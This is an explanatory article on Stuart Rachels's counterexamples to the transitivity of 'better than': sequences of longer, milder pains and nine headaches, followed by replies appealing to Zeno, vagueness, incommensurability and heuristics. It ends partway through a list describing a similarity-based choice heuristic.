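# Stuart Rachels's counterexamples to the transitivity of "better than"

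## The examples and the argument built on them

The philosopher Stuart Rachels argued that "better than" is not always transitive. He thought one thing could be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third, which most people assume is impossible. His counterexamples are sequences of imaginary pains in which each pain is a little milder than the one before it and lasts much longer. Each pain seems worse than its predecessor, yet the last, very long and very mild, doesn't seem worse than the short agony at the start. He set out the argument in a chapter of his dissertation and in an article in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, both from 1998.

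### Transitivity and the line

Rachels argued against the transitivity of "better than", the principle that anything better, all things considered, than a second thing is also better than whatever that second thing is better than. A relation is nontransitive if transitivity fails for it in at least one case. Much of the literature calls such relations "intransitive", but Carlson points out in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* that, strictly speaking, a relation is intransitive only if the inference fails every time. "Mother of" is intransitive in this sense, because if Ann is Beth's mother and Beth is Carol's, Ann is never Carol's mother. Rachels claimed only that "better than" is nontransitive, and he thought exceptions to transitivity were rare.

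Almost everyone assumes that "better than" is transitive. Rachels (1998), in *Hedonic Value*, suggests that part of the reason is that we picture value as a line, with better things further to the right. "To the right of" is plainly transitive, so "better than" seems transitive too. Much ordinary reasoning also depends on transitivity. Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, describes a buyer choosing among seven cars who test-drives two, drops the worse one, compares the winner with a third, and continues this way until one is left after six comparisons. This procedure is sound only if no car dropped along the way can be better than the final winner. Transitivity is also a premise of expected utility theory, the standard account in economics of rational choice under uncertainty.

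Rachels thinks we can give up the picture of value as a line. Philosophers who believe that some things can't be compared in value have already done so, and physicists gave up a similar picture of time. People used to think of all events as points on a single line, which implies that any two events either are or aren't simultaneous, regardless of the frame of reference, and Einstein rejected that. So Rachels treats transitivity as a generalisation with a lot of inductive support that a good enough counterexample could outweigh. The analogy with Einstein only makes it believable that a linear picture could feel like part of what a word means and still be wrong, so whether the linear picture of value is wrong depends on the examples.

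A single failure would refute transitivity, and a long sequence of items can produce one. Suppose that each item in a sequence is better than the next, but the first item, A, is not better than the last. Let X be the earliest item after A that A is not better than. A is better than the item just before X, and that item is better than X, so these three items violate transitivity. If the last item in the sequence is better than A, the sequence is a cycle, which is a stronger result. Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, notes that someone could in principle reject transitivity without believing in cycles, although the most powerful arguments against it involve apparent cycles.

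### From a year of agony to 10^50 years of mild pain

The better-known of Rachels's examples has 26 items, one for each letter of the alphabet. Each consists of the experience of a single person.

- A: excruciating agony, for 1 year
- B: pain slightly less intense than A's, for 100 years
- C: pain slightly less intense than B's, for 10,000 years
- D: pain slightly less intense than C's, for 1 million years
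- and so on, a hundred times longer at each step
- Y: pain slightly less intense than X's, for 10^48 years
- Z: pain slightly less intense than Y's, for 10^50 years

Z's pain is mild in the sense that each moment of it is slightly worse than being unconscious. If the pain were neutral, its extra length would not count against it, and Z might not be worse than Y.

From A to Z, the pains get longer and milder. Each step seems to be a change for the worse, because making a pain last a hundred times as long outweighs making it slightly less intense. Almost anyone would choose a year of agony over a century of something nearly as bad. The durations quickly become absurd, with F already at ten billion years, but the same reasoning applies at each step. Yet Rachels says that Z is not worse than A. In the dissertation he argues mainly for that modest claim, though he adds that he strongly prefers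 Z. In the journal article, as Carlson quotes it, he argues for a cycle in which the outcomes "get worse until they are better".

Some readers may doubt that 25 slight reductions could turn agony into something barely worse than unconsciousness. Rachels tells them to replace "slightly" with "somewhat", or to use a hundred items instead of 26. He also considers what happens to these people after their pain ends. They might die, live normally or go to heaven (as "God's apology"), and he thinks none of these outcomes affects how bad the pain itself was.

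The exact numbers don't matter much. Nebel gives a version where the length only doubles at each step, so that Z lasts 2^25 years, about 34 million. That is still far longer than anyone can picture. Rachels also wanted an example on a human scale, mainly because of doubts about whether we can judge such long periods.

### Nine headaches

The other example fits into a day.

| Headache | Length | Pain |
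|---|---|---|
| J | 5 minutes | an excruciating migraine |
| K | 10 minutes | a pounding migraine, somewhat less bad than J |
| L | 20 minutes | hideous, somewhat less bad than K |
| M | 40 minutes | terrible, somewhat less bad than L |
| N | 90 minutes | dreadful, somewhat less bad than M |
| O | 3 hours | somewhat less bad than N |
| P | 6 hours | somewhat less bad than O |
| Q | 12 hours | somewhat less bad than P |
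| R | 1 day | somewhat less bad than Q, and slightly worse than unconsciousness |

Again, each headache seems worse than the one above it, because it lasts at least twice as long and hurts only somewhat less. But Rachels says that R is not worse than J. He thinks the case against transitivity depends on whether five minutes of migraine can be at least as bad as a day of R's mild pain, and whether eight reductions in intensity can lower J's pain to R's while each step still makes the headache worse overall.

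Rachels first rules out reasons for preferring the short headache, J, to R that have nothing to do with how bad the pain is. One might choose J to get the rest of the day back, so he stipulates that anyone whose headache lasts less than a day spends the remainder unconscious, or in some state neither better nor worse than that. One might also choose J to stop dreading the pain still to come. The philosopher Derek Parfit had argued that people are biased towards the future and would rather have their pains behind them than ahead of them. Rachels therefore assumes that the sufferer feels no dread, or that some pleasure makes up for it.

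After dealing with those, he turns to the people best placed to judge and reports, "Most of the migraine sufferers I've talked to prefer R." He gives no other evidence on the point, and he doesn't say how many people he asked or how he put the question. A preference about remembered pain is also not a measurement of how bad the pain was. Still, the sufferers have felt something close to J and can easily imagine R, while nobody has comparable experience of Z or can imagine it as easily.

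Rachels answers the question about the eight reductions by pointing out that the length doubles each time, so even a considerable drop in intensity should leave each headache worse than the last. He thinks eight such drops are more than enough. R lasts 288 times as long as J. If a headache's badness were just its intensity multiplied by its length, R could fail to be worse than J only if J's pain were at least 288 times as intense. In that case, the drop in intensity would cancel or outweigh the extra length in at least one of the eight steps. Rachels rejects that way of calculating, but the calculation shows that a doubling in length leaves much less room for a drop in intensity than a hundredfold increase does. The steps between neighbouring headaches are less secure than the steps from A to B or B to C, but the comparison between the two ends is much easier to make.

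Rachels thinks the exchange is worth it. He thinks the best reply to the A-to-Z pains is that we have trouble imagining how much badness accumulates over 10^50 years, so our feeling about Z counts for little against all the evidence for transitivity. He disagrees with this reply but admits he has no argument against it. The reply doesn't apply to a one-day headache, which we can easily imagine. The headache example also counts against restricting transitivity to possibilities that might bear on someone's actual choices, since a choice between headaches plainly might. He concludes that the headache example alone outweighs the inductive support for transitivity, and that the two examples together outweigh it more firmly.

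In a note, he makes a cycle from three of the headaches. Suppose P, which lasts six hours, is the first headache in the list that a person should prefer to J, and M is halfway between them. Forty minutes of M are worse than five minutes of J, and six hours of P are worse than forty minutes of M, but J is worse than P. He says he is stating this dogmatically, which seems a fair description, because each of the first two comparisons spans three reductions in intensity, so the case for it is weaker than the case for a single step.

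Both examples have counterparts with pleasures. In one, A is a year of ecstasy, B is a hundred years of slightly less intense pleasure, and Z is 10^50 years of experience slightly better than unconsciousness, which Rachels, borrowing a phrase from Parfit, calls the pleasures of muzak and potatoes. Each item now seems better than the one before it, yet Z is not better than A. The pleasure version of the headache example runs from five minutes of the best sex to a day of lousy sex. These counterparts make it harder to attribute the problem to something peculiar to suffering, such as a special horror of agony.

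### The two principles and the contradiction

Rachels did not explicitly rely on general principles in the 1998 article, as Carlson observes. He supplied them in a 2001 paper, *A Set of Solutions to Parfit's Problems*, and indicated that the argument was the same. The Duration principle is that a slight drop in a pain's intensity does not make up for a very large increase in its length. The Lexicality principle is that no finite length of a very mild pain is as bad as some fairly short period of agony. Both principles have counterparts for pleasures. The name "Lexicality" comes from dictionaries, which order words by their first letter and use later letters only to break ties.

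Lexicality requires only that some fairly short period of agony be worse than every stretch of mild pain. It doesn't imply that all agony, however brief, is worse. In the dissertation Rachels sets the period, "somewhat arbitrarily", at a year.

The argument also assumes that a finite series of slight steps in intensity leads from agony down to mild pain. Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, makes this a separate premise called Finite Spectrum, with steps that are only just perceptible. Their being perceptible bears on whether this is a sorites argument, which repeats a step too small to matter until it reaches a false conclusion.

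1. The pains from A to Z form a finite ladder, each slightly less intense than the one before and a hundred times as long.
2. By the Duration principle, B is worse than A, C is worse than B, and so on down to Z, which is worse than Y. Put the other way round, A is better than B, B is better than C, and Y is better than Z.
3. A is better than B and B is better than C, so by transitivity A is better than C.
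4. A is better than C and C is better than D, so by transitivity A is better than D.
5. Repeating this for each remaining letter gives the result that A is better than Z. It takes 24 uses of transitivity in all.
6. By the Lexicality principle, no finite length of very mild pain is as bad as a year of agony. 10^50 years is a finite length, so Z is not as bad as A.
7. If Z is not as bad as A, then A is not better than Z.
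8. Lines 5 and 7 contradict each other.

So the ladder, the Duration principle, the Lexicality principle and transitivity can't all be right. Rachels rejects transitivity, but the derivation doesn't require that choice, and most of his critics have used it to reject one of the other premises instead.

Philosophers call this a spectrum argument, meaning an argument against transitivity that uses a sequence whose neighbours differ slightly in one respect and greatly in another. The headaches lead to a contradiction in the same way, through eight comparisons between neighbours and seven uses of transitivity. But the headache argument doesn't require Lexicality in full. For the two ends of the sequence, it needs only the judgement that one day of R is not worse than five minutes of J, which a person can accept while believing that a month or a century of R would be worse than J. This weaker requirement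 is an advantage over the A-to-Z pains, apart from how easy the headaches are to imagine.

### Why transitivity would fail

Rachels explains that transitivity might fail because the factors that determine how A compares with C differ, in kind or in importance, from those that determine how A compares with B and B with C. In his examples, the only relevant factors are intensity and length. A difference in intensity always matters, but it matters disproportionately once it is large enough. The extra 99 years outweigh the slight difference in intensity between A and B, but no extra length makes up for the enormous difference between A and Z.

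In the abstract of his journal article, Rachels (1998) places the argument in Temkin's scheme of three kinds of ethical principle that threaten transitivity. The first kind makes different factors relevant to different comparisons, the second applies only within a limited range, and the third implies that a difference of degree can amount to a difference in kind. Rachels uses a principle of the third kind, on which pleasures and pains that differ enormously in intensity differ in kind.

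Rachels's argument requires more than the claim that agony is extremely bad, which is compatible with transitivity. Suppose a year of mild pain scores −1, a year of agony scores −10^60, and a pain's total badness is its yearly score multiplied by its length in years. Z then scores −10^50 and is far better than A. But over the 25 steps from A to Z, the yearly score shrinks by a factor of 10^60, or about 250-fold per step on average, while the length grows only a hundredfold per step. At some step, then, a longer and slightly milder pain must be better than the one before it, contrary to the Duration principle. The same is true of any scheme that gives each of the 26 pains a fixed score and ranks Z above A, because ranking by fixed scores is transitive. For Rachels to be right, the weight of a difference in intensity has to depend on which two pains someone is comparing.

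Temkin later built a general theory around this thought. He distinguishes the Internal Aspects View, on which how good an outcome is depends only on its internal features, from the Essentially Comparative View, on which it can depend partly on what the outcome is compared with. On the second view, "better than" is not guaranteed to be transitive.

Rachels openly accepts that he must give up Hedonic Figuring, a procedure he examines in the next chapter of his dissertation. It gives each experience a number for its intensity, multiplies that by duration and adds up the products. If mild pain is −1 and agony −200, then 201 years of mild pain come out worse than a year of agony. Rachels holds that the year of agony is worse. He objects that the procedure merely asserts a single scale, whereas thinking vividly about the two experiences and asking which we would prefer produces at least some evidence.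 A defender of the single scale could answer that vivid thinking fails when the duration is 10^50 years, so Rachels's explanation is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already share the judgement about A and Z. It does show that the judgements could all be true together, provided that value does not lie on a single scale.

### Temkin's hangnail and the history of the examples

Many readers know the argument from a different case, which Larry Temkin published in 1996 in *A Continuum Argument for Intransitivity*. It begins with two very long lives, one with two years of excruciating torture and the other with four years of torture that is almost as bad. Most people would judge the second life worse. Each later life in the series contains slightly milder suffering that lasts twice as long, until the last contains nothing worse than an annoying hangnail for perhaps thousands of years. Twelve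 doublings turn two years into more than eight thousand. If each life is worse than the one before it, transitivity implies that the life with two years of excruciating torture is better than the life with the hangnail, which Temkin found impossible to believe.

Temkin's version keeps Rachels's structure and mainly adds a more familiar example. Nearly everyone has had a hangnail, while "slightly worse than unconsciousness" is a fairly abstract description of a pain. His later version, in *Rethinking the Good*, replaces the hangnail with mosquito bites. One life has fifteen bites a month throughout and two years of torture, after which a pill erases the memory. The other has sixteen bites a month and no torture. In a lecture to about forty people, everyone preferred a slightly more intense pain to a slightly milder one lasting two, three or five times as long, and all but one preferred the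 extra mosquito bite to the torture. Temkin estimates that well over 95 per cent of the thousands of people he has asked gave the same pair of answers. These were shows of hands at philosophy talks, not experiments, but they make it hard to argue that the judgements are peculiar to Rachels and his friends, though they don't establish whether the judgements are correct.

Rachels devised his example before Temkin devised a similar one, but Temkin published first. Carlson finds an example of roughly this structure in the economist Roy Harrod's *Utilitarianism Revised*, from 1936, though Harrod did not explicitly conclude that betterness is nontransitive. According to Pummer, Parfit was arguably the first to explore spectrum arguments seriously, in 1984, but he never used them against transitivity either. Temkin challenged transitivity in 1987 with a different kind of case, and that article got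 Rachels thinking about the question. Temkin dates the first spectrum argument against transitivity to Rachels's work in 1993 and calls it "entirely original". Temkin's hangnail example drew on drafts of what became Rachels's 1998 article. When Temkin published the example, two years before that article appeared, he credited Rachels with the original version.

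## Whether the judgements really contradict transitivity

Some critics accept Rachels's judgements, or something close to them, and still think "better than" is transitive. They agree that a slightly milder pain can be worse if it lasts much longer, and that the mild pain at the end of Rachels's sequence isn't worse than the agony at the start. But they doubt that the first judgement holds at every step of a finite sequence from agony to mild pain.

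### A descent that never reaches mild pain

Binmore and Voorhoeve (2003), in *Defending transitivity against Zeno's paradox*, compare the argument to an ancient puzzle in which Achilles races a tortoise that has a head start. By the time he reaches the tortoise's starting point, it has moved a little further on, and by the time he gets there, it has moved on again. This can go on forever, so it seems he never catches up.

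A sequence of pains could follow the same pattern. Suppose that for any pain, there is a slightly milder one that would be worse if it lasted long enough. This leaves open how much milder, and if the permitted drop in intensity shrinks at every step, the pains can keep getting milder and worse without ever becoming mild. Then no finite sequence of worsening pains connects agony to mild pain, and the judgements don't contradict transitivity.

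A formula made up for this report shows that this is possible. Give each pain an intensity i and a length d in years, and let its badness be i × d/(1 + d). The fraction d/(1 + d) is one half at one year and approaches 1 as d increases, so a pain's badness grows with its length but never reaches its intensity. The formula gives each pain a single fixed score, so "worse than" is transitive.

A pain of intensity i that lasts d years scores i − i/(1 + d), and a higher score is worse. A, a year of agony at intensity 100, scores 50. Pain at intensity 1 scores less than 1 however long it lasts, so Lexicality holds. A version of the Duration principle also holds, because enough extra length outweighs any drop in intensity smaller than i/(1 + d). For A that limit is 50, so even pain at intensity 51 would be worse than A if it lasted more than fifty years. But a chain of worsening pains that starts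 at A can never get down to intensity 50, because every later pain must score more than 50 and a pain's score is always lower than its intensity.

Now make the drops equal, as one might naturally do with Rachels's list. Twenty-five drops of 3.96 take the intensity from 100 to 1.

| Pain | Intensity | Length in years | Badness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | 50 |
| B | 96.04 | 100 | 95.09 |
| C | 92.08 | 10,000 | 92.07 |
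| D | 88.12 | 1 million | 88.12 |
| Z | 1 | 10^50 | just under 1 |

B is worse than A, as Rachels says, but C is not worse than B, so his sequence fails at its second step. Making C last longer wouldn't change this, because its score can't exceed 92.08. The sequence could continue from B only if the intensity dropped by less than about 0.95. If C had an intensity of 95.5, it would be worse than B, but the next drop would then have to be less than 0.01.

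The formula is consistent, but it isn't a believable account of pain. It makes 10,000 years of B's pain less than 1 per cent worse than 100 years of it. It also makes a neighbouring comparison come out false while the pains are still severe, which is implausible. Rachels finds it tempting to reject one of these comparisons only when the pains are already mild. No one, he says, believes that making a severe pain slightly less intense outweighs making it last a hundred times as long. He defends the comparisons for mild pains too, because such pains are still worse than unconsciousness, and getting rid of 99 per cent of one would be worth a slight increase in intensity. Letting badness level off more slowly helps only a little. The slowest version that keeps a year of agony worse than any length of pain at intensity 1 replaces 1 + d with 99 + d, and the sequence then fails at the third step.

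Temkin once suggested scores of a similar kind. In a passage quoted in Knapp's *Trading Quality for Quantity* (2007), he imagines that torture's badness runs from 0 to 10 and a hangnail's from 0 to 1, with two years of torture at 7. Prolonging the hangnail only adds decimal places to its score. If scores were fixed in this way, one of the steps between the torture and the hangnail would have to fail.

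### Carlson's repair

Carlson accepts that there is a gap in the argument but thinks it is easy to close. He finds two readings of the premise that a slightly milder pain is worse if it lasts much longer:

- For any pain, there is some small drop in intensity that enough extra length would outweigh.
- There is some small drop in intensity that enough extra length would outweigh for any pain.

On the first reading, the size of the drop can depend on the pain, and Carlson agrees that no contradiction follows. On the second, the same size of drop must work for every pain. A drop of 3.96 gets from 100 to 1 in 25 steps, and a drop of 0.01 does it in 9,900. Either way the list is finite, and with the right lengths each pain on it is worse than the one before, so the argument against transitivity is valid. The made-up formula satisfies the first reading and violates the second.

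Carlson concedes that the second reading is logically stronger, but he finds it just as plausible and sees a hint of it in Temkin's remark that the intensity of the suffering decreases "slowly, but steadily". Equal drops are slightly awkward, because a drop of 3.96 is 4 per cent of A's intensity but 80 per cent of Y's, which is hard to call slight. However, the argument doesn't need equal drops, only steps that eventually reach mild pain. Cutting the intensity by about 17 per cent each time also gets from 100 to 1 in 25 steps.

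Carlson also answers that the first reading is enough if people can distinguish only finitely many intensities of pain. The objection requires infinitely many, and he doubts that people can discriminate that finely. If someone could tell apart a thousand levels, a list that went down by at least one level each time would end within a thousand items. In the made-up formula, the third drop has to be less than 0.01 on a scale of 100, and it's doubtful that anyone could feel so small a difference.

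Rachels and Temkin could also do without general principles and rely on a particular sequence. Temkin is attracted to this approach. He says that even if one of the principles is questionable, he finds it compelling that some sequence of the right kind exists. The nine headaches suit this approach well, since they involve only eight steps and the last headache is mild by stipulation. Anyone who wants to keep transitivity, and agrees that the day-long headache isn't worse than the migraine, has to reject one of eight specific comparisons.

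So the comparison with Zeno doesn't save transitivity, but it helps identify what a defender of both transitivity and Lexicality must accept. In any finite series of intensities from agony to mild pain, there must be a step where no extra duration makes the milder pain worse. Otherwise we could choose a long enough duration at each step and end up with a mild pain worse than a year of agony. It would be strange if this happened at a sharp line between two nearly identical intensities, though a blurred line might be easier to accept.

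### Whether the argument is a sorites

Many people's first reaction to the A-to-Z pains is to object that the argument must be a sorites. In a standard sorites, a man with a full head of hair isn't bald, and losing one hair never makes anyone bald, so it seems to follow that a man with no hair isn't bald either. The argument fails because "bald" is vague: it has borderline cases and no definite cut-off. Pummer calls the sorites objection one of the most popular objections to spectrum arguments, if not the most popular, though he quickly sets it aside.

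Rachels replies that the individual steps in a sorites argument make no difference, whereas each step from A to Z makes the pain worse. Parfit later defended a similar argument about populations with essentially the same reply.

The reply correctly describes a difference between the two kinds of argument, but Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, shows how to extract a sorites argument from any spectrum argument. Thomas uses pleasures, but the method works equally well for pains. Pain at B's intensity would be worse than A if it lasted long enough. If this is true of one intensity, it seems to be true of the next one down, since we could always make the pain longer again. Repeating this step brings us to Z's intensity, where Lexicality implies that it's false. Each step makes the pain worse, as Rachels says, but no step seems to change whether pain at that intensity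 would be worse than A if it lasted long enough.

The hidden sorites doesn't refute Rachels. Suppose one pain is worse than A, and a second pain, longer and slightly milder, is worse than the first. Concluding that the second is also worse than A requires transitivity, which he rejects. But people who accept transitivity can now treat the puzzle as an instance of a familiar problem that already arises for "bald" and "tall".

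### Vagueness in "better than"

Comparisons can be vague. "Taller than" seems precise, even if "tall" is vague, but Thomas gives "hairier than" as a counterexample. It can be vague how many hairs a head has, if some are half detached, and how the number of hairs weighs against their distribution. In the same way, it might be vague how a pain's intensity weighs against its length.

Knapp uses vagueness to defend transitivity, as Mozaffar Qizilbash does in *Transitivity and Vagueness* (2005). Knapp starts by observing that people often accept a trade-off only up to a point. Someone might accept a bit less contentment in exchange for work that people still read fifty years after the author's death, but refuse the same exchange if it made the author's life unhappy. Because "happy" is vague, some lives are borderline cases, and Knapp thinks we can neither assert nor deny that the exchange makes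 those lives better.

For pains, the line might be between awful and not awful. Extra length can outweigh a small drop in intensity if both pains are awful or neither is, but no length can outweigh the change from awful to not awful. In the borderline region, two neighbouring pains aren't definitely on the same side of the line, so the longer one isn't definitely worse. The Duration principle is then false as a claim about every step, but we can't point to any step where it definitely fails, which may be why it seems true. Toby Handfield, another defender of transitivity, doubts that this works. Handfield thinks two similar pains could both be borderline cases of "awful" while one was still definitely worse than the other.

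Thomas offers an example in which vagueness is clearly the right diagnosis. Say that one pleasure "outdoes" another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has a greater total intensity over time. Suppose we make an ecstatic pleasure very slightly less intense but much longer. The new pleasure seems to outdo the old one, because its total intensity is greater and such a small drop surely can't stop it from being ecstatic. After enough of these steps, the pleasure is barely noticeable and never ecstatic, so it doesn't outdo the first. "Outdoes" is obviously transitive, so the problem must be that "ecstatic" is vague. Here too, each step seems to make a real difference, since each pleasure seems to outdo the one before. Rachels's reply to the sorites objection therefore can't show that vagueness is irrelevant to spectrum arguments in general.

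Thomas uses supervaluationism to explain why the steps seem true. On this theory, a vague statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. Suppose there are twenty acceptable places to draw the line in the middle of Rachels's list, each at a different step. Each of those steps then holds on nineteen of the twenty ways, so it is nearly true and easy to mistake for true. But on each of the twenty ways, a step fails, so it is false that all 25 steps hold.

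Temkin objects that a spectrum argument goes in the wrong direction for a sorites. A man losing his hair gets closer to being bald, whereas each of Rachels's pains is worse than the one before, yet the last isn't worse than A. Thomas answers that the spectrum still involves a gradual change of the right kind. B is worse than A under every acceptable way of making "worse" precise, later pains are worse than A under fewer and fewer of them, and Z is worse than A under none.

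This view has an odd consequence, at least if there is a single cut-off. Suppose that Z is better than A and that, on one way of being precise, only the step from M to N fails. Then N is better than everything from O to Z, Z is better than A, and A is better than everything from B to M. By transitivity, N is the least bad pain on the list and M is the worst, although N is only slightly milder than M and lasts a hundred times as long. Thomas's general reply to objections about cut-offs is that theories of vagueness have to explain them away for words like "ecstatic" too. But the pleasures on either side of that cut-off can be nearly alike in every respect, whereas this one separates the least bad pain on the list from the worst.

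Thomas claims only that no objection based on the common structure of spectrum arguments can rule out vagueness as a diagnosis, not that it is the right diagnosis of every such argument. One could still object that value isn't vague. Thomas cites an argument by the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield that robust moral realists must locate any moral vagueness in the world itself and not just in our language or knowledge, which is a controversial idea.

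### Pains that are neither better nor worse

Handfield (2013), in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, suggests that some neighbouring pains are incommensurate, meaning that neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good. He imagines a man choosing between neighbours on a list of twelve experiences, from a month of excruciating torture to a mosquito bite that lasts for years. The man usually prefers the shorter and more intense one. But he can't decide between years of bad flu and even more years of migraine, so he keeps whichever he already has. A small cash bonus for switching doesn't change his mind, though it should if he thought the two were equally bad. He also gets stuck this way at one other point on the list.

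He has to find two pairs of neighbours incommensurate, because transitivity would rank a single pair. Suppose that H and I are the only incommensurate neighbours in Rachels's list. I is better than Z, Z is better than A, and A is better than H, so I is better than H. If P and Q are incommensurate too, this no longer follows. Every pain from Q to Z is better than every pain from A to H, and those from I to P can be incommensurate with both groups. There is then no cycle, and no pain is better than the shorter, slightly more intense one before it. Someone choosing from the whole list could reasonably pick I or Q, since no other pain is better than either.

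Handfield uses a single comparison with a definite length instead of Lexicality, because he doubts that anyone can weigh millions of years of a mosquito bite against torture and thinks the single comparison is more secure. He finds the Duration principle the least plausible premise because it covers every pair of neighbours on a long list, while the comparison between torture and the mosquito bite is between two very different things. He admits that each step seems right on its own and that he can't say where the gaps are, but he points out that Temkin can't say where transitivity fails either. Rachels does suggest where it fails, with his cycle of three headaches.

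Handfield thinks that vagueness is just one way for a ranking to have gaps, and that the gaps themselves save transitivity. Thomas replies that gaps alone don't explain why the argument was tempting. If two neighbouring pains are incommensurate, it is unclear why the longer one should seem worse, rather than the shorter one. Thomas thinks gaps and vagueness work together, since some neighbours could be incommensurate while it was still nearly true that the longer one was worse. In unpublished work, Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz try to explain why the longer pain seems worse without appealing to vagueness. They let incommensurability come in degrees, so that one thing can be "almost better than" another.

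The size of Rachels's steps is a problem for all of these proposals. A small bonus may not settle a choice between incommensurate options, but a large enough one often does. If pain I is a hundred times as long as pain H and still not worse, would it be worse if it were a million times as long? Handfield can say yes, because he never claimed that mild pain can't eventually be as bad as agony. A defender of both Lexicality and transitivity can't say yes at every step, and has to hold that somewhere on the list, making a person's pain slightly milder makes up for prolonging it by any finite amount.

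## Which judgement might be mistaken

Other defenders of transitivity accept that the judgements contradict it and conclude that at least one of the judgements is false, though it is harder to say which. *The Costs of Transitivity* (2015), for example, accepts that Temkin's judgements conflict with transitivity but mostly leans against giving transitivity up. The exception is a troubling case involving infinity.

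### Broome and the logic of comparatives

The philosopher John Broome rejects the judgement about the two ends of the sequence. He thinks that comparatives are transitive because of what they mean, and that "better than" is the comparative of "good", just as "taller than" is the comparative of "tall". If he is right, no example could refute transitivity, and some length of mild pain must be worse than a year of agony.

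Broome picks this judgement because it concerns enormous quantities, and he thinks nobody's intuitions about those deserve trust. In *Weighing Lives*, Broome (2004) says we need a carefully developed moral theory instead, even more than engineers need theirs. A bridge collapse can reveal an engineer's bad calculation, but nothing like that reveals a mistake in ethics. This is a fair reason for caution, though it applies to moral theories as well as to intuitions, since no such event would reveal that a theory had wrongly ranked Z below A.

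Broome's reply has the drawback of implying that a pain only slightly worse at each moment than being unconscious would, if it went on long enough, be worse than a year of torture.

Rachels grants that transitivity has conceptual appeal but doesn't think this settles the matter. If the picture of value as a line has become part of what "better" means, he says, we should revise the concept, as physicists revised the concept of simultaneity. The old picture of time may still be part of what ordinary speakers mean. That would explain why relativity can sound incoherent to them, for instance when they hear that a twin who travels fast enough comes home younger than the twin who stayed behind.

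But physicists had supporting measurements that didn't depend on how anyone was used to thinking about time. Rachels has only judgements about pains, and those are what Broome doubts.

As a compromise, Temkin has suggested keeping "better than" transitive but limiting its scope, and using a similar, nontransitive concept for the difficult cases. Rachels asks why we would need both, since the nontransitive concept could cover every case. Someone who agrees with Broome could reply that the nontransitive concept isn't about what is *better*. The dispute would then be partly about the word "better", and we would still have to decide which pain to prefer.

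### Three seconds of agony

There is also a direct argument that Z is worse than A, which doesn't ask anyone to imagine 10^50 years. Rachels sets it out himself, as three claims that can't all be true:

- A million years of mild pain are worse than three seconds of agony.
- A period of pain is exactly as bad as the sum of its parts, as long as each part lasts at least three seconds.
- 10^50 years of mild pain are not worse than a year of agony.

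A year contains about 10.5 million periods of three seconds. Each can be paired with a million years of mild pain. If the million years are worse in every pair, and badness adds up, then about 10^13 years of mild pain are worse than the whole year of agony. Z lasts far longer than that, so Z is worse than A, which contradicts the last claim. Rachels says that a year contains 10 billion such periods, which gives 10^16 years. His figure is about a thousand times too high, but the argument also works with the correct one.

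He then looks for evidence about each claim that doesn't depend on the other two. He supports the claim about Z by saying that thoughtful people who know suffering overwhelmingly prefer any length of Z's pain to a year of agony. The claim about sums also seems right to him. People can suffer in three seconds, even though a pain lasting a millionth of a second may be too short to be bad at all. And a long pain is bad because of how it feels, which consists in how its parts feel, although the philosopher G. E. Moore thought that two bad things could form a whole much worse than the sum of its parts.

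That leaves the comparison between three seconds of agony and a million years of mild pain, which Rachels finds too hard to decide by intuition. The Victorian writer Edmund Gurney thought torture and moderate pain were incommensurable, so that any amount of torture was worse. The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that cautious people don't act as if this were true, since they don't accept huge amounts of moderate pain to avoid the smallest extra risk of agony. Rachels answers that this behaviour is weak evidence, because people dislike pain that is certain and tend to ignore small chances. Most cautious people would probably take a 0.1 per cent chance of three horrible seconds over the mild pain, even if accepting the mild pain were wiser. He concludes that there is no solid evidence either way about the three seconds, and he rejects this claim because the other two have support.

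Lexicality and the claim about sums together imply that no amount of mild pain is worse than three seconds of agony. If some finite length of mild pain were worse, then 10.5 million times that length would be worse than a year of agony, which Lexicality rules out. So Rachels must also accept that three seconds of agony are at least as bad as a million years of mild pain, every moment of which is worse than nothing. Many people would deny this. His position is close to Gurney's view, and is much harder to accept than the original judgement about a year.

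Rachels might be able to avoid this. He admits that it is controversial whether badness can be added up, and offers a weaker version of the claim about sums, on which a period of pain is bad for just the reasons that its parts are bad. He thinks this can replace the original claim, but to derive the contradiction from it, we would also have to assume that one whole is worse than another whenever each of its parts is worse than the corresponding part of the other. Someone could deny this assumption if they think that the weight of a difference in intensity depends on what is being compared.

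### Whether large numbers are to blame

Rachels admits he has no argument against Broome's doubt about enormous quantities, but that doubt doesn't apply to the nine headaches. Someone who sides with Broome could keep transitivity there by rejecting the judgement about the first and last headaches. They would then have to say that a day of R is worse than five minutes of migraine, and they couldn't blame the mistaken judgement on large numbers.

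One way to say this is that R is worse than J even though a person should choose R when those are the only options. R would be worse because it compares less favourably with other headaches that aren't on offer. Rachels replies that the same reasoning could overturn any comparison, and that nobody could say which of the endless unavailable options should count.

Knapp thinks it would be complacent to treat the puzzle as one about absurdly long lives, since everyday trade-offs have limits too. People may be less than straightforward to spare a friend embarrassment but refuse to tell an outright lie. They may also give others slightly more or less than they deserve for the sake of equality but refuse to commit an injustice. Knapp also cites a case from T. M. Scanlon. Equipment has fallen on a man called Jones in the transmitter room of a television station and is giving him extremely painful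 shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him no matter how many people are watching, whether one million or a hundred million.

These cases make it less likely that the judgement about Z is just a side effect of the number 10^50, but they don't all have the structure Rachels needs. Knapp allows that a great enough accomplishment might make up for an unhappy life, so a long series of small sacrifices for greater accomplishments need not make things worse overall. Jones's case is closer to Lexicality, but Scanlon uses it to argue about what we owe to each other, not about which outcome is better. Rescuing Jones could be right even if interrupting the match were, in total, the worse outcome.

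### A shortcut that produces cycles

Voorhoeve, who made the comparison with Zeno together with Binmore, later offered a psychological explanation of the judgements. Voorhoeve (2008), in *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example to the acyclicity*, argues that people may reach them by a mental shortcut, which would be a reason not to trust them. Voorhoeve and Binmore, in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, describe the shortcut, which comes from work by the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Ariel Rubinstein. A person choosing between two options that differ in two respects goes through up to three stages:

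1. If one option is better in both respects, choose it.
2. If the options are similar in one respect only, ignore that respect and choose the option that is better in the other.
3. If neither stage settles the matter, use some other rule.

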